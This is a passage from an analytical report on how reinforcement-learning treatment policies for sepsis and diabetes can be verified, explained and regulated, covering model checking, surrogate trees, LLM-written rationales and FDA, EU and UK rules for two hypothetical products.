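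COOL-MC builds the chain by following the policy. It feeds the network the 47 average measurements that describe a state, records the resulting dose, adds every state the patient could reach next, and continues until it finds no new ones. The chain for Gross's policy has 35,045 transitions, compared with 112,821 in the full model. In a much larger model, this reduction could make the calculation possible even if checking every policy were impractical.

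The method uses only the network's output in each state, so an opaque policy is no harder to check than a readable one. It also avoids the main difficulty of off-policy evaluation, which had to rely on the few patients whose doctors happened to treat them as the policy would have.

### What the exact results mean

| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Highest survival that any policy can achieve | 0.8751 |
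| Lowest survival that any policy can produce | 0.633 |
| Lowest achievable chance that a patient reaches severe organ failure | 0.4428 |
| Survival under the trained policy | 0.8751 |
| Survival under the trained policy without ever receiving either treatment | 0.2159 |
| Maximum fluid without vasopressor at some point under the trained policy | 0.5414 |
| Maximum doses of both at some point under the trained policy | 0.1029 |

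The trained policy achieves the best possible survival, but this is less impressive because the network was guided by optimal doses during training. Gross first used the model checker to calculate an optimal policy and trained the network to copy it. The network was then trained on 25,000 simulated stays, while a "shield" replaced any suboptimal dose with a randomly chosen optimal one.

Some of its doses may also be arbitrary. If doctors commonly gave only one treatment in a state, the benchmark gives all 25 doses the same effect there, and the shield accepts any of them as optimal. A doctor might find some of these doses alarming, but they would not lower the survival score.

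The calculations are exact only for the benchmark, whose probabilities come from records made between 2001 and 2012 and inherit the confounding in those records. The results that Choudhary and colleagues report for other policies give reason for caution, because a policy that picks treatments at random and one that imitates the doctors both achieve 78% survival. They explain that only common treatments remain in the benchmark, so even random choices are reasonable. Another possible reason is that doctors matched their treatments to details that the states leave out, in which case the benchmark would undervalue their choices and could overstate the benefit of departing from them.

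A hospital that adopts the policy therefore shouldn't expect survival to rise from 77% to 87.5%. Choudhary and colleagues say nobody should use the benchmark to guide medical practice, and Gross repeats the warning. They also note that abrupt changes in vasopressor dose can disturb the heart's rhythm, and that a policy based only on the patient's current state may recommend many such changes.

Model checking is more useful for specific questions about safety. Gross suggests asking how likely the policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues counted instances of a similar hazard in past records, whereas COOL-MC could calculate its probability across every course of illness that the benchmark allows. A doctor would still have to decide when low blood pressure makes withholding vasopressors unsafe.

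### Reliance on the previous fluid dose

Gross measured the importance of the network's inputs in two ways. The first was to disconnect one input from the network, rebuild the chain and recalculate survival. The second was to shuffle one input's values between states and see how much the recommended doses changed. Both methods ranked the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours as the most important input, and the second ranked it first in 93.4% of states.

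Gross concludes that the policy may have learned simply to continue or adjust the last dose, without responding properly to the patient's condition. Such a policy could fail with patients whose previous dose did not suit their illness. The survival score was perfect, so it gave no reason to suspect this. But the importance scores do not establish that the pattern is a fault, and there are at least two other explanations.

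The previous dose may indicate how ill the patient is. As Zhao points out, the sickest patients receive different treatments for reasons that the record captures incompletely. If a doctor gave a lot of fluid because the patient looked terrible, the dose carries information that is missing from the other 46 measurements. A policy could reasonably use that information while doctors choose the doses. But it has the same weakness as the asthma rule, because once doctors start following the policy, the previous dose increasingly reflects the policy's own earlier advice and the information disappears.

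The pattern may also be an effect of training. The network copied a policy that assigns doses by a state's identification number and does not use the measurements. It had to reproduce those doses from 716 fixed sets of averages, so any input that helped tell the states apart would have been useful. Another network could give identical advice while relying mostly on blood pressure, for example. Gross reports importance scores for only one trained network, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary between networks.

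A developer could compare several networks trained with and without the previous dose. Those without it might well reach the same survival, since the remaining averages probably distinguish the states. That result would show that the input is unnecessary in the benchmark, but not whether using it is good medicine. To judge that, the developer would need cases in which the previous dose and the patient's condition point to different treatments, and doctors to assess the policy's advice.

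Doctors themselves have good reasons to consider earlier doses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, found a policy that seemed to give earlier doses too little weight. In one group of patients with low blood pressure, who had already received a lot of fluid and needed high levels of oxygen, the policy recommended both fluid and vasopressors. Doctors were divided between that combination and vasopressors alone, and some may have withheld fluid for fear it would collect in the lungs. An importance score cannot show whether a policy uses the previous dose for a reason like this.

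### Comparing the expected results of two doses

A doctor who disagrees with a recommendation will often want to know why the software prefers it to the dose she had in mind. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*, propose a method that turns the user's alternative into a second policy, simulates what would happen under each policy, and describes the differences in terms the user understands. In a pilot survey about a simple navigation game, the 82 participants tended to prefer explanations of a whole policy to explanations of a single action. Explaining the whole policy makes sense for sepsis too, because the forecast for one dose depends on the doses that follow.

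*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) presents a related method that explains a policy only where it differs from one the user already knows. In a hospital, the known policy could be the local sepsis protocol, so doctors would not have to read about cases where the software recommends the same treatment.

Both methods produce behaviour explanations. Those from the first method are easy to mistake for clinical justifications because they concern outcomes doctors care about. "75% survive with the low dose and 65% with the high dose" sounds like a medical reason to choose the low dose. In the invented vasopressor example, the program forecast these figures even though the high dose was better for every patient. The comparison would justify choosing the low dose only if better evidence, such as a randomised trial, supported the difference.

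The simulation can also misrepresent the policy. If the developers have no explicit model of how patients move between states, van der Waa and colleagues suggest training a separate one. The doctor would then see that model's forecast, which may differ from the values the policy used to make its choice.

### Splitting the reward into parts

Many sepsis policies pursue several goals at once. The reward in *medDreamer* (2025), for example, combines survival with changes in organ failure and lactate, using weights that clinicians set in advance. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes how a program can learn a separate value for each part of the reward. The parts add up to the total, so a user can compare two actions goal by goal. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the result a reward difference explanation. An invented comparison of two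 vasopressor doses might look like this:

| Part of the reward | Low dose | High dose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 6.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Organ failure | −1.0 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| Lactate | −1.5 | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.9 | +0.4 |

The policy recommends the high dose even though it forecasts worse survival, because the expected improvement in lactate outweighs everything else. A doctor could reasonably object that lactate matters mainly as a sign of how the patient is doing. She could not raise this objection if she saw only the totals or a list of influential measurements.

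This behaviour explanation is unusually helpful because it shows which goals the developers gave the program. It does not justify those goals or show that the forecasts are right. The labels can also mislead. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the SOFA organ-failure score rates the circulation partly by the dose of vasopressor the patient is receiving. The −0.4 in the table might therefore mean only that the patient got more of the drug, though a doctor would naturally read it as a forecast of organ damage.

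Gross's policy and the original AI Clinician have only a survival reward, so they have no separate goals to compare. *TalkToAgent* (2025) also breaks down an action's value by the expected timing of each reward, but this would add little for policies that receive their whole reward at the end.

### Approximating the policy with a decision tree

A developer can also train a short decision tree to imitate the network. The tree might recommend vasopressors if blood pressure is below one threshold and lactate is above another, a rule that a doctor could follow in seconds. The tree is a post-hoc explanation of the network's behaviour, and Rudin's objection applies because the doctor does not know where the tree and the network disagree.

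*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) measures fidelity as the percentage of states in which the tree and the original policy choose the same action. A high percentage can be misleading for a long course of treatment. Under the best policy in ICU-Sepsis, a stay lasts about 11 steps on average. If a tree matched the network at 90% of steps, and its errors were independent, it would match all 11 decisions for only about 31% of patients. The errors could also be concentrated among very ill patients, who account for few of the states.

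Real trees may fall short of 90% agreement. In *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF*, a heart failure study that did not involve reinforcement learning, small trees agreed with the underlying models of treatment benefit in about 78% to 82% of cases. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports that some simple models built to imitate a network closely matched its outputs but were less accurate than the network, and sometimes less accurate than a simple model trained directly on the data.

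Users can also understand a tree without understanding the policy. The SILVER researchers asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to work out which action a tree would choose in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. This tested whether they could read the tree, but not whether they could predict what the original policy network would do.

A good tree can be put to better use as a policy in its own right. A developer can build its Markov chain and calculate patient survival under it in the benchmark. If survival is nearly as high as under the network, the hospital could consider using the tree alone, as Rudin would recommend, and it would no longer matter how accurately the tree imitates the network.

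Zhang and colleagues took a similar approach and made their policy readable from the start. From 15,653 intensive-care stays, they identified 19 groups in which doctors had treated similar patients differently. The policy makes recommendations only for these groups and follows usual practice otherwise. Clinicians could inspect every recommendation, and their comments led the team to add inputs and focus on patients with clearly low blood pressure.

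The inspection also showed that two of the three versions of the policy recommended no treatment for the groups with the most severe low blood pressure. Zhang and colleagues think the program may have learned that treatment made little difference because these patients usually did badly anyway. A readable policy makes such questionable advice easier to find, but a doctor could easily talk themselves into accepting it by assuming there was a better reason for it, such as that intensive care often involves too much treatment.

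### Rationales written by language models

Two systems from 2026 add an explanation in ordinary medical language. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) describe the first in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. A language model trained on doctors' past choices proposes eight doses, some of which may be the same. A separate network sets aside less certain estimates where it can, then picks the dose with the highest estimated value. Another language model writes a rationale only after the dose is chosen, using that dose and the patient's recent measurements.

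This order prevents a persuasive argument from influencing the dose. It also means that the rationale is not a behaviour explanation, because the model that writes it never receives the estimated values that determined the dose. Pei and colleagues say this, and add that the rationale does not guarantee clinical correctness. It is an attempt at a clinical justification, which a doctor has to check against the patient and the medical evidence.

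The researchers checked the rationales for 1,000 decisions against the patients' data. For example, the rationales mentioned shock more often when lactate was high, and kidney problems more often when the relevant blood test was abnormal. This test is useful for checking the facts, but it does not show that those facts support the dose. The training examples were explanations that a model had generated for doctors' past treatments. The researchers did not study how clinicians would use the rationales.

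The main danger is that the model has to produce a justification for any dose it is given. In one demonstration, the system recommends continuing a large volume of fluid for a patient who has stable blood pressure, normal lactate and a lot of fluid already in her body. An imaginary reviewer notices that the recommendation conflicts with her condition and lowers the dose. A real doctor might do the same, or might accept a fluent justification about maintaining blood flow.

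In *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*, Kumar, Saran and colleagues (2026) give their language model more information: the patient's condition, the selected treatment and relevant passages from a collection of expert knowledge about sepsis. A doctor could check those passages if the screen also displayed them, much as she could check the guidelines behind OncoFlow's cancer recommendations.

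One sample rationale attributes vasopressor treatment to persistently low blood pressure and raised lactate. This is medically sensible but may not be why the system chose the drug. Two other models can override the reinforcement-learning policy when they assign a high enough probability to fluids or vasopressors. The recommendation might therefore come from a prediction of what doctors would usually do, and the rationale would be the same in either case.

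Kumar and colleagues describe the rationales as clinically sound, but print only two examples and report no ratings by clinicians. A stronger test would have the language model write rationales for deliberately wrong doses. If these were as convincing as the rationales for the right doses, doctors could not use them to tell good advice from bad.

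## How the rules apply to two hypothetical treatment policies

The two products in this section are invented, and the conclusions about them are analysis, not official rulings. Product A advises intensive-care doctors every hour on fluid and vasopressor doses for patients in septic shock, using readings from the bedside monitor. Product B ranks the possible next drugs for a patient with type 2 diabetes at a routine clinic visit. Both are neural networks trained on past patients' records with deep reinforcement learning.

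| US criterion | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse images, signals or patterns | Fails, because hourly readings form a pattern | Passes if it uses only separate test results |
| Works from medical information | Fails for the same reason | Probably passes |
| Supports the professional's judgment without directing it | Fails, because it gives a specific dose | Passes, because it gives a prioritised list |
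| Lets her review the basis of the advice | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Depends on what the developer discloses |

### Hourly doses in septic shock

Example 24 in the FDA guidance is software that analyses hourly heart-rate and blood-oxygen measurements and alerts a clinician when a patient is getting worse. The FDA considers it a device, even if it takes those measurements from the health record, because the FDA treats the measurements as a pattern and the software gives a specific output for a time-critical decision. Product A uses the same kind of data and goes further by recommending a dose.

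The developer could drop the monitor feed and use only blood tests and the vital signs that nurses record from time to time, which the FDA generally doesn't count as a pattern. But two other examples are devices even though they use no monitor data. Example 11 is an alarm for conditions such as sepsis. Example 29 checks a patient's symptoms, diagnosis and blood level of digoxin, and indicates an antidote if the risk of poisoning is high. A doctor could probably follow that reasoning in a minute, but the software is still a device because it gives a specific directive and the decision is urgent. Changing a vasopressor dose in septic shock is at least as urgent.

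Product A would be a device even if its developer supplied good trial evidence and a perfect account of how the network chose each dose. It would still analyse a pattern, and the doctor would still have to act before she could review the material. The FDA's leniency towards single recommendations would not help, because it excuses only a failure of the third criterion.

By contrast, the guidance describes a program that suggests several intravenous fluids based on a daily blood panel. That program can avoid device regulation if it meets the fourth criterion. Product A's developer could make its software similar by updating the advice once a day, offering several options, and no longer recommending vasopressors or using monitor readings. But the software would then be of little use in septic shock, where a patient's condition can change within the hour.

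The closest real product the FDA has reviewed is Edwards Lifesciences' Acumen Assisted Fluid Management, authorised in November 2020. The software predicts how a patient will respond to fluid and offers suggestions. Innolitics lists the intended patients as adults having surgery. The special controls for this type of device (FDA, 2024) require the manufacturer to test it in representative patients, validate the algorithm on independent data, assess usability and build in safeguards against fluid overload. The labelling must describe how the device comes to issue recommendations and the key assumptions behind them.

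That is a general behaviour explanation, and the order does not require a separate one for each suggestion. Product A probably could not reach the market as an equivalent of this device, because it also sets vasopressor doses and treats a different group of patients. Its developer would probably have to ask for a new classification or apply for full premarket approval.

### Ranking the next diabetes drug

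Product B uses the patient's diagnosis, age, weight, current drugs, kidney function and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past two to three months. Doctors ordinarily discuss this information with each other. If the developer added the trace from a continuous glucose monitor, the product would fail the first criterion.

A prioritised list of treatments meets the third criterion, and a learned policy can produce one by sorting the drugs by estimated value. The list may look more certain than it is. If the top three drugs have values of 71, 70 and 52, the first two are nearly tied, but a doctor who sees only the order cannot tell.

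The result then depends on what Product B discloses. It would have to identify its inputs, its training and validation data, and the key variables behind each patient's ranking, which were the three gaps in the mammography model's disclosure. It would also have to flag missing inputs and show each drug's warnings, which the list of depression treatments left out.

A treatment policy also needs disclosures that the guidance does not mention. Zhao proposes an "evidence card" that would list every part of the reward, how often doctors took each action, and the share of decisions for which the records give little support. The doctor should also know which later treatments the ranking assumes. Product B might rank a mild drug first on the assumption that the patient will start insulin in six months. If he refuses injections, a different drug may be better now.

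Validation is harder than it was for the mammography model, whose developer could compare its advice with the cancers that doctors later found. *Chronic Kidney Disease-Mineral and Bone Disorder Management in 4D*, which discusses learned drug sequences for kidney patients, points out that patient records very often contain no correct answer. They show what happened after the doctor chose a drug, but not what would have happened with a different one. Product B's developer would have to run a trial or rely on off-policy evaluation, despite its weaknesses.

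### Are past records an accepted source?

The FDA guidance refers several times to "well-understood and accepted sources". It defines them as sources that reflect widely accepted medical knowledge supported by scientific evidence, such as textbooks, clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. It is unclear whether a policy learned from clinic records is based on such sources.

On a narrow reading, the phrase applies only to the inputs. Textbooks explain why HbA1c and kidney function matter in diabetes, so Product B would pass. One of the guidance's examples fits this reading, because a heart-risk calculator loses the FDA's leniency if it adds genetic data whose relevance nobody has established. The FDA also accepts machine learning as a general approach, and its objections to the mammography model concerned missing information, not the use of past cases for training.

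A broader reading would cover the step from the inputs to the ranking. A doctor can look up why kidney function matters, but not why this combination of age, weight and test results puts one drug above another. The network derived that ranking from the records, which may leave out the reasons for past prescriptions. If doctors avoided a drug in frail patients and did not record frailty, the drug would look better than it is. Under the guidance, recommendations should also rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". Publishing the policy in a journal would help, but a single paper would not make the finding widely accepted.

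The narrow reading fits the wording better, so Product B could probably stay outside device regulation if its developer disclosed enough. The FDA would then never check whether the rankings help patients. The developer could reduce the risk to patients by listing only drugs that current guidelines recommend for the patient and linking each one to its trials. A doctor could then confirm that every drug on the list was reasonable, but the network would still choose the order, which the trials might not support.

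### What Europe and Britain would expect

Both products would be medical devices in the European Union because they use a patient's data to recommend treatment, and they would probably also need review by a notified body. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that Prof Valmed, a decision-support tool that uses a language model to search guidelines and published literature, received European approval in 2025 as a class IIb (moderate-risk) device. Product A's task is considerably riskier than searching guidelines.

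If medical devices stay under the AI Act's high-risk rules, Articles 13 and 14 will apply to both products from August 2028. Product A's developer would have to enable doctors to interpret and override a new dose every hour while treating the patient. A list of influential inputs would be weak evidence that doctors could do this. A simulation that included some wrong doses would be better, although the Act does not specifically require one.

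Patients would usually have no right to an explanation of either product's logic, since neither use is among those Article 86 covers and a doctor makes the final decision. This could change if a hospital connected Product A directly to the infusion pumps. The dose would then be a solely automated decision, and the patient could ask for the logic under the GDPR.

In Britain, Product A would almost certainly be a device. Product B's status could depend on how the MHRA eventually treats low-risk decision-support tools. To justify Product A's opacity under BS/AAMI 34971, the manufacturer could compare the network with a readable policy, such as the one Zhang and colleagues built for patients with low blood pressure. If the readable policy performed as well, the manufacturer would have little justification for using the network.

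### Insulin dosing as a precedent

US regulators have already authorised software that chooses drug doses without explaining each dose. In June 2018 the FDA authorised the DreaMed Advisor Pro, which uses glucose readings to recommend changes to a patient's insulin treatment. FDA's *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018) requires the manufacturer to document how the device generates its recommendations, show that they are clinically valid, and reduce the risk from dosing errors. The manufacturer must also provide "robust data" showing that users can understand and correctly interpret the advice. Devices of this type must not deliver insulin automatically.

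An automated insulin system combines a glucose monitor, a pump and software that adjusts the dose. The Medtronic 670G, approved in 2016, was the only such system on the US market until the FDA authorised Tandem's Control-IQ software in December 2019, according to JDRF's *FDA Authorizes a Second Artificial Pancreas System*. Healio's *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable insulin dosing controller* (2019) explains that the FDA had reviewed earlier dosing software through the high-risk route, as part of a fixed system. Control-IQ can work with compatible pumps and monitors from different makers, and the FDA placed it in the moderate-risk class.

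The evidence included a study of 168 people with type 1 diabetes. The American College of Physicians' *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable, automated insulin dosing controller* (2020) reports that the software delivered insulin safely and effectively in that study, with limited user input outside mealtimes. The main risks it lists are late or incorrect doses if the devices lose contact or someone exploits a security flaw.

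The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets the conditions for similar products. Manufacturers need clinical data, a study showing that intended users can operate the device safely, a training plan, and a design that keeps treatment safe when a connection fails. The device must log its commands, alarms and malfunctions, and the FDA can require further data collection after sale. None of the conditions requires an explanation of individual doses. Medtronic obtained clearance for another controller under the same rule in February 2026, according to the FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026).

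This is good evidence that regulators will accept tested performance in place of explanation, even when nobody reviews each dose. But insulin is an easier case than septic shock. The monitor measures glucose every few minutes, doctors broadly agree on what level is safe, and the software can soon correct a poor dose. Product A's readings also change quickly, but its purpose is to keep the patient alive. Better blood pressure does not guarantee survival, and the outcome may not be clear for weeks.

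The insulin controllers are also not known to be reinforcement-learning policies. No treatment product that its maker or the FDA describes as based on reinforcement learning appears to have received US authorisation by late 2026, though this is hard to rule out. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* puts the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450. Two recent products come fairly close:

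- UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, uses a language model to talk to people with type 2 diabetes about their medication. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* explains that it calculates insulin instructions from settings that the patient's own clinician has chosen, so it does not apply a learned treatment policy.
- The MeRT System uses machine learning to predict the best magnetic brain-stimulation settings for each patient from recordings of brain and heart activity, according to *FDA In Motion*. That article does not describe it as reinforcement learning.

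### Eight clinicians and an insulin adviser

A Chinese research team has tested what explanations add to a model's insulin advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes the model, which the team developed from hospital records and had previously linked to a proof-of-concept trial of reinforcement learning. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 past cases, first unaided, then with the model's dose, and finally with an explanation as well, with at least a week between stages. The researchers measured how far each dose was from the one a panel of three specialists recommended.

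| Help from the software | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The clinicians were significantly more accurate with the dose and explanation together than without help, but adding the explanation to the dose made no statistically significant difference. The gains were mainly among the four junior clinicians. Everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The senior clinicians became more confident even though their accuracy hardly changed.

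When the researchers shuffled the explanations as a check, the benefit shrank, and in some cases the clinicians did worse than without help. Juniors were the most affected. This suggests that the clinicians were reading the explanations, unlike the doctors who rarely opened those for antibiotic advice. However, the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the apparent harm may have been clinicians sensibly losing confidence after reading a nonsensical explanation.

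How the team produced its explanations is also a concern. The team started with a method related to SHAP that also scores pairs of inputs, and specialists then identified results that contradicted medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been halved the day before and his glucose had risen afterwards. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose. The specialists considered that wrong, so the team added a rule that made the explanation show the combination raising the dose instead.

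The rules changed the explanation method but not the dosing model. If the model had treated the combination as a reason for less insulin, the original explanation exposed a fault that the corrected one hid. Agreement between the ten most important inputs and the specialists' own choices rose from 58.6% to 80.6%, but this measures only how medically sensible the explanations looked. A regulator who asked for explanations from Product A or B that doctors find convincing could encourage the same kind of correction.

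### What a reviewer could ask for instead

A reviewer could first ask for firm dose limits enforced outside the network. Zhao argues that limiting a policy's average harm may not be enough when a rare error is severe, and that some actions may need to be blocked individually. Product A could cap the hourly increase in vasopressor and block more fluid when the patient shows signs of overload. Product B could exclude any drug that is unsafe at the patient's level of kidney function. The software should also be able to withhold advice, for example when a patient is unlike anyone in the training records.

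Product A would need to run silently for a period and then undergo a trial to show that its remaining recommendations are better than usual care. If 30% of patients die under usual care and the policy would reduce this to 27%, a trial would need about 7,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of Product B could show an effect on HbA1c in a few months with far fewer patients, but its effect on heart attacks or kidney failure would take years to measure.

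*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 AI devices authorised by the FDA up to August 2024, in which only 8% of the investigations were prospective and 2% were randomised trials. Asking for a randomised trial of Product A would therefore be demanding by current standards, but it would still be reasonable, because a wrong dose can kill a patient within hours and doctors cannot reliably recognise a subtly wrong one.

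After launch, the developer should record what the software recommended, what the doctor gave and what happened to the patient, and compare the results across hospitals and patient groups. It should decide in advance what would make it withdraw an update or suspend the product. It also has to retrain carefully, because once doctors follow the policy, new records partly reflect the policy's advice, and a network trained on them could learn to repeat the policy's mistakes.

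The FDA could impose most of these conditions on Product A as part of its authorisation. If Product B stays outside device regulation, the clinics that buy it will have to ask for them.
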